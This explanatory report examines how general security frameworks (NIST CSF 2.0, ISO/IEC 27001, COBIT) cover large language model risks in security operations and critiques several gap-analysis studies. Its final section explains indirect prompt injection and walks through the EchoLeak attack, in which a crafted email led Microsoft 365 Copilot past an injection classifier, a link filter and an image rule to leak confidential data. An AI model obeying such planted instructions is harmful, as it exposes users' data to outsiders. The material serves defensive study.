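# Why general cybersecurity frameworks miss risks specific to large language models in automated processes, real-time analysis and incident response

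## What do general security frameworks ask of automation, monitoring and incident response?

A security framework is a published set of outcomes or controls that an organisation uses to plan and check its security. The three most relevant here are the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and COBIT, a framework for governing information technology from the professional association ISACA. All three are general, covering organisations as different as hospitals and banks, and systems as different as mail servers and payroll programs. Organisations have since given some of the work these frameworks govern to large language models. The models also cause security incidents of their own, and critics argue that the frameworks miss some of the resulting risks.

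A large language model (LLM) has learned from large amounts of text and produces its output piece by piece from the text it receives. An LLM that is given a sign-in record and asked whether it looks suspicious will write an answer. An agent is an LLM with tools that let it take actions as well as write text. It might look up where the user signed in last week, or lock the account. A wrong sentence and a wrongly locked account call for different safeguards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) therefore separates a model's output from an agent's decision, and both from the agent's action. Since 29 September 2026, US agencies have used "Super Intelligence" (SI) for all AI, so the titles of their later documents use that name for ordinary LLMs and agents too.

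Much of the daily work of security falls to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and handles alerts. The team may be in-house or an outside provider. It monitors events, which *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines as any observable occurrences that involve computing assets, such as a login attempt or the installation of an update. Real-time analysis means examining events as they arrive, soon enough to act on them. There are usually far too many for people to read, so software filters them and raises alerts on those that look wrong. The SOC then triages the alerts, deciding which are real, how serious they are and who should deal with them.

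Process automation, in which software carries out steps without a person doing each one, was part of security long before LLMs. Two kinds of tools do most of this automation. Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers logs from many sources and looks for connections between them. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software runs prepared sequences of steps, such as opening a ticket or isolating a laptop.

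### Outcomes, controls and management systems

An outcome in the CSF describes a result and leaves open how an organisation achieves it. For example, outcome RS.MA-03 is "Incidents are categorized and prioritized". A control is a measure that prevents, detects or corrects a security problem. To achieve RS.MA-03, a company might use a control in its ticketing program that requires a category and a severity before anyone can close an alert. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, audits and reviews that an organisation uses to choose its controls and keep them working. An outside auditor can certify a management system.

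These differences affect what a claim of conformity shows. A company that has achieved RS.MA-03 categorizes and prioritizes its incidents, but the wording doesn't specify how often the category must be correct. A certificate shows that a company selects and reviews its controls systematically, but doesn't give an error rate for any of them. This hardly matters for a ticketing rule, which either works or visibly fails, but it matters more when a model that is right most of the time assigns the category.

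### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

Version 2.0 of the CSF, released on 26 February 2024, has six Functions (NIST, 2024). Govern covers strategy, policy and oversight. Identify covers understanding the organisation's assets and risks, and Protect covers its safeguards. Detect covers finding and analysing possible attacks, Respond covers acting on a detected incident, and Recover covers restoring normal operations. The Functions are divided into 22 Categories, which contain 106 Subcategories that each state one outcome.

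NIST describes the outcomes as "not a checklist of actions to perform" and lets each organisation choose how to achieve them, with links to catalogues of controls and worked examples. The outcomes are not specific to any sector, country or technology, and NIST explicitly extends them to AI, cloud and mobile systems. The CSF therefore does not exclude LLMs, but an outcome broad enough to fit every technology may give a security team very little guidance on a particular one. NIST also notes that AI carries many kinds of risk beyond cybersecurity and privacy, and refers readers to a separate AI Risk Management Framework for them.

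The two Categories under Protect most relevant to automated work are PR.AA and PR.PS. PR.AA covers identity, authentication and access for services and hardware as well as human users, so it applies to a script or an agent with its own account. One of its outcomes, PR.AA-05, includes the principles of least privilege, under which each account has only the permissions its job needs, and separation of duties, under which one person cannot complete a sensitive task alone. PR.PS covers the platforms on which the work runs. Its outcomes include configuration management, software maintenance, secure development practices and log generation.

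Monitoring belongs to the Detect Function. Its continuous monitoring Category (DE.CM) covers networks, the physical environment, the activity of staff and outside service providers, and hardware, software and data. Under adverse event analysis (DE.AE), analysts or tools study the observations, combine sources, estimate the impact and scope, bring in outside threat intelligence, pass the findings to the right people and tools, and declare an incident when events meet criteria the organisation set in advance.

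Under Respond, the RS.MA Category covers managing incidents, which includes triaging, categorizing, prioritizing and escalating them, and deciding to begin recovery. RS.AN covers investigation, including finding the root cause, preserving evidence and estimating how far the incident has spread. RS.MI covers containing an incident so that it doesn't grow, and eradicating it by removing its effects and the attacker's ways back in.

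### Incident response and the meaning of "incident"

NIST's guidance on incident response, Special Publication 800-61r3, builds on these Functions. Nelson and colleagues issued it in April 2025 to replace a guide from August 2012. The older guide described incident response as a cycle of four phases that a separate team carried out when an incident occurred. That suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and usually over within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. In the new model, Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation; Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response; and organizations apply lessons to all six Functions as soon as they learn them.

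The publication is a Community Profile, a selection of CSF outcomes with priorities and advice for a shared purpose. NIST's later Cyber AI Profile is another. Nelson and colleagues rate every outcome under Detect, Respond and Recover as a high priority. They left out most of the practical instructions in the 2012 guide because, they say, the details change too often and differ too much between technologies for one static document. A SOC will therefore find neither a procedure for a misbehaving LLM nor a full procedure for ransomware.

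Some of the advice concerns automation. Organisations should tune their monitoring to reduce false positives (harmless events taken for attacks) and false negatives (attacks taken for harmless events) "to acceptable levels", which each organisation defines for itself. They should consider letting security software carry out some containment automatically, for example by quarantining malware or moving an infected machine to an isolated network. Incident handlers should still be able to take such actions manually, either instead of the automatic ones or in addition to them. This advice assumes that somebody can tell when manual action is needed.

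Nelson and colleagues distinguish adverse events from incidents. An adverse event is any event with a negative consequence, whatever its cause, including a power failure, but the publication covers only adverse events in cybersecurity. Further analysis shows whether an incident has occurred. They take their definition of a cybersecurity incident from a US statute, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. It is an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or that violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law or the organisation's rules on security and acceptable use.

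Neither half of that legal definition mentions an attacker, so it can cover an incident without one. But the publication's examples, which a SOC would use to train its staff and write its criteria, all involve an attacker who floods a service with requests, steals administrators' credentials, deploys ransomware or tampers with a supplier's software.

### ISO/IEC 27001 and COBIT

ISO/IEC 27001:2022 sets requirements for an information security management system, and an organisation that meets them can be certified. Its numbered clauses cover subjects such as planning, internal audit and management review. Annex A lists 93 controls in four themes: organisational, people, physical and technical. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* traces them to the 114 controls of the previous edition, many of which the 2022 edition merged, and marks 11 as new. One of these is A.8.16,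 on monitoring activities.

An organisation does not have to adopt all 93 controls in Annex A. It assesses its own risks, decides which controls it needs, and writes a Statement of Applicability that lists them, explains why they were chosen, records whether they are in place and justifies any Annex A controls left out. The earlier edition described the annex as a comprehensive list, but the 2022 text, as ANSI records, describes it as "a list of possible information security controls", to which an organisation can add its own. A company may therefore include controls for its LLMs in a certified system, but whether it does so depends on its risk assessment identifying the danger. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42001, applies the management-system approach to AI.

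COBIT deals less directly with the SOC. ISACA's *COBIT 2019 Framework* (2018) covers all the information and technology an enterprise uses, whether or not the IT department runs it, and separates governance from management. Governance, usually the board's job, means setting direction and checking performance, while management means planning, building, running and monitoring. COBIT describes which decisions the enterprise has to make, how to make them and who should make them, but it leaves the technical decisions themselves to the enterprise.

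COBIT 2019 has 40 objectives in five domains, one for governance and four for management, according to ISACA's *Employing COBIT 2019 for Enterprise Governance Strategy*. Each objective is tied to one process and to other components such as organisational structures, skills, culture and policies, which ISACA illustrates with BAI06, the objective for managing IT changes. The central objective for security operations is DSS05, Managed Security Services. *Integrating MITRE With COBIT* (Curtis, 2022) lists the seven processes of DSS05, which range from protecting against malicious software to monitoring the infrastructure for security-related events.

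The three frameworks overlap enough for organisations to combine them, and ISACA has offered a credential in using COBIT 2019 with the NIST framework. The table is an unofficial mapping that matches their parts by subject.

| Task | NIST CSF 2.0 | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | COBIT 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated work | PR.AA identity and access; PR.PS platform security | A.5.3 segregation of duties; A.5.15 access control; A.8.32 change management | BAI06 IT changes; DSS05.04 user identity and logical access; DSS06 business process controls |
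| Monitoring | DE.CM continuous monitoring; DE.AE adverse event analysis | A.8.15 logging; A.8.16 monitoring activities; A.6.8 event reporting; A.5.25 assessment of events | DSS05.07 monitoring for security-related events |
| Incident response | RS.MA management; RS.AN analysis; RS.MI mitigation | A.5.24 planning; A.5.26 response; A.5.27 learning; A.5.28 collection of evidence | DSS02 service requests and incidents |

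Change management, in the first row, means that someone assesses and approves a change to a system before it goes live. Segregation of duties is the ISO name for what NIST calls separation of duties.

### A stolen password, from log entry to recovery

Suppose an attacker signs in as a clerk in the accounts department at 02:40, using a password the clerk typed into a fake login page a week earlier. The system authenticates the attacker (PR.AA-03), and the only trace is a log entry with the time, account and network address. That entry exists because the company generates log records and makes them available for monitoring (PR.PS-04; A.8.15 in the ISO standard).

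Monitoring software reads the line within seconds. Outcome DE.CM-03 applies because it covers unusual patterns in staff activity, and so does DE.CM-09, under which Nelson and colleagues recommend watching authentication attempts for unauthorised use of credentials. The clerk has never worked at night, and the address is in a country where the company has no office. Neither fact proves misuse, since the clerk could be travelling or awake late. The SIEM software then correlates the sign-in with information from another source (DE.AE-03), a new rule in the clerk's mailbox that forwards every message containing "invoice" to an outside email address. It raises an alert and opens a ticket for the SOC (DE.AE-06).

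To decide whether this is an incident under DE.AE-08, the SOC compares what it knows with the criteria it wrote beforehand and takes known false positives into account. An analyst checks the travel calendar, finds no trip, and declares an incident. A fixed rule or an LLM could have applied the same criteria. DE.AE-08 states the same outcome for all three, although they make different mistakes.

The next step is triage, in which the analyst confirms that the report is valid and makes a first estimate of severity and urgency (RS.MA-02), then assigns the type "account takeover" and a priority (RS.MA-03). Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival, so an account that can enter payments comes before, for example, an infected display screen in the lobby. If the analyst had rated the case too low, it would have waited until morning.

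During the investigation (RS.AN-03), the analyst traces the sequence back to the fake login page. The intruder has entered a payment to a new supplier, but it has not gone out because separation of duties requires a second employee to approve it. The analyst also searches other mailboxes for the phishing message and finds that two more people received it. This search is needed since Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial one can leave an incident running on other targets (RS.AN-08). The analyst records each step in the file (RS.AN-06).

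The analyst contains the incident (RS.MI-01) by ending the open session and blocking the outside address, and eradicates it (RS.MI-02) by removing the forwarding rule and disabling the account. Software could have done all of this at 02:41, but it might have locked out an employee who really was travelling. Recovery (RC.RP) begins in the morning. The clerk gets a new password, the IT staff verify that the account and mailbox are clean before putting them back into use (RC.RP-05), and the incident lead declares the recovery complete and files an incident report (RC.RP-06). The company then adds a second login factor for everyone who can enter payments, an improvement under ID.IM-03.

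## Who says the frameworks miss LLM risks, and on what evidence?

The claim that general frameworks overlook LLM risks in automation, monitoring and incident response took its present form in one study by McIntosh, Susnjak and colleagues (2024). *From COBIT to ISO 42001* looked at sixteen frameworks, standards and laws, selected the four that cover governance, risk management and compliance together, and rated each one's readiness for LLMs. The four were CSF 2.0, COBIT 2019, ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001:2023. The February 2024 preprint and the revised version published in *Computers & Security* that June both conclude that the frameworks allow ample use of LLMs but do too little to address the risks.

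### The rubric

The study divides security work into seven activities. For each, the rubric lists a possible use of an LLM, a risk of that use, and a requirement the authors drew from the draft of the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. These are the entries for the three activities this report covers.

| Activity | Use of the LLM | Risk | Demand drawn from the draft AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
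| Process automation | Understanding and writing ordinary language | Misleading content | Compliance, transparency, human oversight |
| Real-time analysis | Processing data as it arrives | Bias, unpredictability, slow responses | Timely and unbiased responses; real-time safeguards |
| Incident response | Detecting and reporting incidents automatically | Misclassification of incidents | Rapid AI-driven incident recognition; measures against misclassification |

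"Misleading content" is the paper's term for what most people call hallucination, fluent text that is false. In a SOC, it could be a ticket summary that mentions a login that never happened. Bias in real-time analysis would mean giving different verdicts on two sign-ins that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the employee's name. Misclassification means putting an event in the wrong class, such as labeling an account takeover as a forgotten password.

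"AI-driven incident recognition" means that an AI detects an incident, whoever caused it. The paper cites Article 62 of the draft for this, but elsewhere summarises that article as a duty to report serious incidents to the authorities. The journal version kept the draft's article numbers, several of which changed in the final law.

The rubric has no entry for harmful actions by an agent or for prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that an LLM reads and the model follows it as an instruction. The list reflects how LLMs were used in 2023, when most organisations used them to write and summarise.

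### How a framework passed or failed

McIntosh and colleagues gave each framework a pass or a fail on three questions for each activity: whether it supports the use of LLMs, whether it deals with the risk, and whether it is ready for the AI Act. They chose this over a graded score because the frameworks are abstract, and a finer scale would suggest false precision. They list as a limitation that pass/fail oversimplifies a continuum.

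The researchers made the first assessment themselves. They then gave their conclusions, with the relevant framework passages and supporting evidence, to OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and asked each model to judge the analysis and point out omissions. If either model rejected a conclusion, or agreed for different reasons, the researchers restarted the analysis, even when an objection looked like a hallucination. In that case, they presented their evidence more clearly the next time. Once both models agreed, two independent experts in governance, risk and compliance reviewed the result. If the experts rejected it, the lead author went back to reading the frameworks.

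### The marks

In the preprint, CSF 2.0 scored 1 out of 7 on LLM risks, COBIT 2019 and ISO 27001 each scored 2, and ISO 42001 scored 4. The journal version gives the marks for the three activities as follows.

| Activity | Question | CSF 2.0 | COBIT 2019 | ISO 27001 | ISO 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process automation | LLM risks | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| | AI Act | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
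| Real-time analysis | LLM risks | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| | AI Act | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Incident response | LLM risks | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| | AI Act | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |

On process automation, real-time analysis and incident response, the four frameworks failed the risk question in ten of twelve cases and the AI Act question in seven of twelve. They did better on the other four activities, where they passed the risk question in seven of sixteen cases. Process automation is the only activity on which all four failed the risk question.

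The authors gave similar reasons for the fails. For process automation, they found that no framework had specific provisions on misleading content. For real-time analysis, they thought the CSF had relevant categories but no concrete measures against bias or delay, and they found no mention of either problem in ISO 27001. For incident response, they judged the CSF, COBIT and ISO 27001 too general to address misclassification by an LLM.

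COBIT passed the risk question on real-time analysis because the authors thought an organisation "could extend" the framework's risk optimisation objective, EDM03, to LLMs. ISO 42001 passed on incident response, but the provisions the authors cite for its passes concern data management, system logs and security knowledge, not misclassified incidents.

The two versions differ mainly on the CSF. The preprint by McIntosh and colleagues is dated 24 February 2024, two days before NIST released the final CSF 2.0, so it assesses the draft. The journal version assesses the final text and raises the CSF's score on LLM risks from 1 to 2, but its table still shows only one pass for the CSF in that category. The extra mark may be for security training, where McIntosh and colleagues softened their criticism after noting an outcome on training for specialised roles. The change from the draft to the final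 CSF makes little difference here, because their explanations of the CSF's three fails in the table above are word for word the same in both versions.

Two more totals in the journal version are one higher than the number of passes shown. The CSF scores 5 for supporting LLM use but has 4 passes, and ISO 42001 scores 4 for the AI Act but has 3. The ISO 42001 error is probably in the row on policy and compliance, where the standard is praised in the text but marked as a fail in the table.

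### Problems with the method

The references to ISO 27001 are a more serious problem. McIntosh and colleagues say they assessed the 2022 edition, but they cite A.16.1 for incident management, which is the 2013 numbering. In the 2022 edition, Annex A controls run only from A.5 to A.8, and Darapaneni and colleagues list incident management at A.5.24 to A.5.28. McIntosh and colleagues also cite A.12.4.1 for separating development, test and live environments. Even in the 2013 edition, A.12.4.1 covered event logging and A.12.1.4 covered separation of environments, so someone seems to have swapped two digits.

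The authors may have worked from the old text, or from the new one with an old index beside it, so a reader can't be sure that they assessed the edition they name. The edition matters most for real-time analysis, because A.8.16, on monitoring activities, was new in 2022. Reading A.8.16 would probably not have changed the mark, though, since it mentions neither biased nor slow AI.

The checking procedure could end only in agreement, because the authors repeated it until both models agreed. This discarded anything the models' disagreements might have shown. A model also isn't assessing the framework independently when it sees a conclusion together with the evidence chosen to support it. The authors don't report how often they restarted the procedure, for which cells they did so, or how far the human assessors agreed before discussing their answers.

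There was also little reason to trust the models' judgements. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) still describes a lack of research on whether LLMs can assess security risks on their own. In tests reported in *An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026), a general-purpose model named the same three threats (unauthorised access, data breach and malware) for a hospital and for a factory with industrial control systems. A model that gives such generic answers may readily agree that a framework "lacks specific guidance".

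Only two human experts checked the analysis, and the journal version acknowledges that this may be too few to generalise from. They also reviewed it only after it was finished and two models had endorsed it. Having each expert mark all the cells separately would have been a better test, because people who assess security often disagree. *An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture* cites work by Freund and Jones in which different assessors reached meaningfully different findings about the same organisation.

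The marks themselves suggest that the standard for a pass moved about:

- COBIT fails the risk question on incident response because it has nothing tailored to misclassification. It passes the AI Act question on the same activity, although measures against misclassification are part of that question.
- ISO 42001 gets the opposite marks on the same two questions.
- The authors write that ISO 42001 "partially meets" the AI Act's demands on real-time analysis, and mark this as a pass. They write that it partially covers security training, and mark that as a fail.

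The largest inconsistency is between the questions on use and on risk. ISO 27001 scored 7 out of 7 for supporting the use of LLMs, although it never mentions them. The authors explain that its "flexible and technology-agnostic approach" lets an organisation apply its controls to new technologies. On the risk question, however, the lack of any mention of LLMs counts against it.

The result of ten fails out of twelve therefore depends heavily on what counts as a pass. If a framework had to name the LLM risk explicitly, both passes would probably become fails. If a general provision that an organisation could extend to LLMs were enough, as it was for COBIT's EDM03, most of the fails would become passes. The study does establish that the CSF, COBIT and ISO 27001 contain no provisions written for LLMs, but anyone can check that by searching the texts, and the scores add little to it.

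### Can a framework cover a risk it doesn't mention?

It can, and the three risks in the rubric come out differently.

Misclassification is the easiest risk for a general framework to cover. An LLM that miscategorises half of a company's incidents defeats the purpose of RS.MA-03, the CSF outcome on categorising incidents, just as a careless analyst or a bad rule would. But the CSF includes no acceptable error rate and no instruction to measure the actual rate.

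Bias is harder to match to a CSF outcome. The closest is DE.AE-08, which covers declaring incidents by preset criteria, and fixed criteria imply that similar cases are treated alike. But the outcome is worded as if whoever applies the criteria will do so evenly, and a security team could satisfy it without ever comparing two similar cases.

The framework does have a gap around misleading content. Under RS.AN-06, an organisation records what its investigators do and preserves the integrity and provenance of the records. If an LLM writes up the investigation and invents a finding, the organisation still meets this outcome as long as the file shows which model wrote the text and nobody alters it afterwards. The outcome protects records against tampering but does not address errors already present when they were made.

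So the pass/fail marks group together an unmeasured risk, a risk that the wording covers only by implication, and a risk that the most relevant wording does not cover at all. An organisation would need to respond differently to each.

### The argument over technology neutrality

The main objection to the study is that the frameworks leave out technology-specific detail on purpose. NIST made the CSF's outcomes technology-neutral, and its online guidance describes them as the "what", while supporting resources help with the "how". ISO 27001 likewise leaves the details to each organisation's risk assessment. On this view, looking for the word "hallucination" in the CSF's core text is a poor test, because that level of detail belongs elsewhere.

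Neutrality has practical advantages too. A list of LLM controls from 2023 would mostly cover chatbots, with little on agents, and organisations would still be certifying against it years later. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, say that frameworks organised by function, like the CSF, protect against known and unknown threats "even as technologies change". The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, took a similar line in its review of standards for AI. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Minding the Gap?*, the agency asked for technical guidance on how to apply existing software-security standards to AI, which suggests that it thinks those standards do apply.

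The reply is that an outcome gives no protection if nobody knows how to test it. Even Ee and colleagues say a weakness of functional frameworks is that users struggle to judge how well the frameworks cover the threats. They recommended a detailed catalogue of controls for advanced AI, noting that NIST had about a thousand for ordinary cybersecurity and that AI had no equivalent.

More recent work finds the same problem in frameworks written specifically for AI. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) says that the AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 42001 "mandate that risk be assessed but do not prescribe how". *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) argues that NIST's AI framework and the machine-learning principles of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre provide no mechanism for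 turning evidence about a system into a result a second assessor would reproduce. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), regulators and organisations lack practical ways to verify compliance with AI security standards, partly because risks such as poisoned training data don't fit existing audit procedures.

If AI frameworks don't give assessors a test, more general frameworks are unlikely to provide one. Some caution is warranted, though, because two of these papers propose their own remedies for the gap they describe, one a taxonomy and the other a set of executable rules.

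Part of the complaint is also much older than LLMs. Darapaneni and colleagues note that the software company SolarWinds held an ISO 27001 certificate throughout the period when attackers had compromised the system that built its products. McIntosh and colleagues review a literature that finds little empirical evidence that the CSF, COBIT or ISO 27001 improve security. Supporters in that literature argue more modestly that the frameworks raise awareness, give the industry a common language and collect agreed good practice. If the existing provisions do little to improve security, a new clause on LLMs would probably do little too.

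The state of testing could make LLMs a special case. When a framework requires least privilege, an auditor can check it by listing the accounts and comparing their permissions with the staff's jobs, a method that is decades old. Comparable tests exist, at least in outline, for two of the three risks of using an LLM in a SOC. A team can measure misclassification by running the model on past incidents with known answers, and can look for bias by changing an irrelevant detail in an alert and checking whether the verdict changes. Neither test requires a new framework, but neither is in the CSF, COBIT or ISO 27001, so a team that only follows those texts has no particular reason to run them.

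Misleading content is harder to deal with. A free-text summary has no single correct version to compare it with, so someone has to check its statements against the logs, which takes up much of the time the automation was supposed to save.

Technology neutrality therefore justifies the CSF's general wording, but organisations still need profiles and supporting guidance for the detail it leaves out. These include the NIST profile that marks where standard practice is enough for AI.

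### Later gap analyses

Three later studies also report gaps, but they were counting different things.

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) audited three documents written for AI: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and data protection toolkit of the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read them line by line for "security concerns", meaning recommendations that could weaken security if followed as written. They found 28 in the NIST framework, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 78 in ALTAI, for a total of 136.

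The procedure was better than the one in *From COBIT to ISO 42001*. The researchers first worked independently, then measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Alpha was between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Four industry experts then reviewed a selection of the concerns, weighted towards the most serious, and a concern was kept only if at least three of them accepted it.

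The experts sometimes overruled the researchers. The ICO toolkit advises organisations to consult their data protection officer on whether their processing is lawful. The researchers had judged this advice too vague to enforce, but after talking to the experts, they accepted that an organisation could make it enforceable by documenting the consultation.

The headline numbers are less reliable. The abstract says that NIST's framework "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed", which sounds like a share of all AI risks, but the paper defines it as the share of the auditors' concerns that they rated high or extremely high. The paper's table shows 17 such concerns out of 28, or 61 percent. The section on ALTAI also reports 28 concerns, with the same severity breakdown as NIST's, although the table lists 78 for ALTAI.

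The study's 136 concerns are also not a count of missing LLM risks. Most would apply to any AI system, and some to any system that handles personal data. For example, the ICO toolkit suggests mapping data flows but doesn't require it. The auditors adapted their method from a 2020 study by Stevens and colleagues that found 148 issues in three digital compliance standards. Researchers were evidently finding loose wording in security standards before LLMs were a concern, and some of the problems they find in AI standards are presumably also loose wording.

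Jakobs, Haufe and colleagues argue in *Adapting Cybersecurity Governance Frameworks to Manage Risks in Generative AI Systems* (2025) that the risks security teams associate with LLMs exceed the scope of the CSF and ISO 27001. They name prompt injection, data leakage, adversarial manipulation (inputs designed to make a model err) and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's outputs. They propose the Minimal AI Information Security Control Set, which adds safeguards for AI to the established standards.

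They tested the set on scenarios from healthcare and financial technology. Continuous monitoring and incident response proved critical in both. Healthcare also needed ethical guardrails and privacy protection, while financial technology needed ways to detect adversarial inputs and to secure the interfaces between programs. Continuous monitoring and incident response are already in the CSF and ISO 27001, which suggests that those frameworks cover the right topics but need more detail. However, scenarios devised to test a proposal are weak evidence that it would work in a company.

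The most recent of the three studies, *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026), lists ten causes of failure and rates how well five frameworks cover each one: fully, partially or not at all. Three of the frameworks are general (the CSF, ISO 27001 and COBIT) and two are specific to AI (NIST's AI framework and ISO 42001). Of the 50 ratings, 21 are "none". The general frameworks receive "none" in 14 of their 30 ratings and "full" in only three, which are for supply chains (the CSF and ISO 27001) and for keeping data within a country's legal reach (ISO 27001).

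Two of the causes concern a SOC directly. No framework gets credit for addressing alert fatigue, in which false alarms exhaust analysts and they miss real attacks. None of the general frameworks gets credit for addressing opaque AI decisions, which the authors take to include people's tendency to accept an AI's output uncritically. Most of the other causes are institutional, such as procurement rules that don't cover AI or understaffed security units.

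Shadow AI, the use of AI tools by employees without the organisation's knowledge, is one of the institutional causes, and it weakens the case for technology neutrality. All five frameworks are rated "none" for it. Salahuddin and colleagues point out that COBIT assumes decisions about technology go through formal channels, and that a chatbot an employee opens in a browser doesn't appear on the asset register that organisations keep under ISO 27001. If a framework leaves the details to a risk assessment, the assessors have to know that the LLM is there.

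The authors acknowledge that these ratings are their own judgement, made without interviews, case studies or formal coding. The paper also shows signs of haste. Its text says that the frameworks don't address the "governance vacuum", the lack of any unit responsible for employees' use of AI, but its table gives all five partial coverage. The paper credits NIST's AI framework with an "Explain" function just after listing the framework's four functions, none of which has that name. It also bases a full rating for the CSF on outcomes SC.AS-01 and SC.AS-02, which don't exist in version 2.0.

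| Study | Documents | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McIntosh and colleagues | CSF 2.0, COBIT, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 | Fails on the LLM risks of seven activities | 19 of 28 |
| Madhavan and colleagues | NIST's AI framework, ICO toolkit, ALTAI | Passages that could weaken security if followed | 136 |
| Jakobs and colleagues | CSF, ISO 27001 | No tally; threats that call for extra controls | A control set, tried on scenarios from two sectors |
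| Salahuddin and colleagues | CSF 2.0, ISO 27001, COBIT, NIST's AI framework, ISO 42001 | "None" ratings for ten causes of failure | 21 of 50 |

The studies agree that an organisation can't rely on the frameworks as they stand. But each study used its own list of problems, so their figures can't confirm one another. Studies that cover similar issues can also disagree. McIntosh and colleagues find that COBIT meets the AI Act's demands for transparency and human oversight of automated processes, while Salahuddin and colleagues give it no credit on opaque AI decisions. All four studies are based on documents or invented scenarios. None compares organisations that follow a framework closely with those that don't to see which have more trouble with their LLMs.

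## Which assumptions behind standard controls fail for an LLM?

The gap analyses mostly list risks missing from a framework, with less explanation of why a control that has worked for decades on ordinary software would stop working on an LLM. Usually the control fails because it depends on a property that ordinary programs have and LLMs lack.

### Instructions and data stay apart

NIST's catalogue of controls, Special Publication 800-53, includes input validation (SI-10). For example, a quantity field on a web form rejects letters. Input validation works because the developer can define valid data in advance and the data can't change the program's instructions.

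An LLM application does not keep instructions and data in separate places. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 8 December 2025, gives the example of a recruitment tool. The application adds a candidate's CV to the developer's instruction to score it against the job's requirements. Both become one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. If the candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it, that instruction affects the prediction through the same calculation as the developer's. The model may ignore the hidden instruction, but nothing in the mechanism forces it to. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker writes something that the system will later read, without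 touching the system.

Databases once had a similar weakness, which attackers exploited through SQL injection. An attacker types part of a database command into a search box, and a badly written application pastes it into its own command. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the application defines a command with a blank in it and the database treats whatever fills the blank as a value, even if it looks like a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) credits this fix, rather than better recognition of malicious queries, with solving the problem. A prompt in ordinary language has no such blank, so David C thinks there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection.

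Developers can put tags around outside text and warn the model not to obey it, but these labels are more text in the same sequence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends them as good practice but says they are not a hard security boundary.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved a limit on what the model can do by itself. They asked how reliably anyone could tell, from the model's internal numbers, whether a piece of text came from the developer or from outside. If both are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

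$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

Total variation distance (TV) measures how well the numbers for trusted and untrusted text separate, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.9, even a perfect detector would be wrong 5 percent of the time. Overlap is certain at the model's input, where a word gets the same numbers whoever wrote it. Overlap is only an assumption in the deeper layers, where context has changed the numbers. The theorem rules out a guarantee of safety inside the model, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed. It also doesn't apply where a separate program decides which actions to allow.

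Measured success rates for prompt injection have fallen. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injections in the company's own test, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor. On a separate set of 1,810 attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded in an estimated 8.5 percent of cases, down from 27.0 percent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 2.0 percent success rate on Gray Swan's test for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios.

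These are good results for a single email, but an attacker can send many. If each email had a 0.21 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, 1,000 emails would give an 88 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and most attackers are less skilled than OpenAI's automated attacker, so the figure only illustrates how a small rate adds up.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, got past several safeguards in a row. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data by sending one email, without the recipient clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public sources:

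1. The email was worded as a normal business request to a human reader, and Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about an internal matter. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files and followed its hidden request to put confidential details into a web address in the answer.
3. A filter that removed outside links missed one way of writing them.
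4. The address belonged to an image, which the employee's software loaded automatically. A rule allowed images only from approved sites, but an approved Microsoft service fetched this one on the attacker's behalf.

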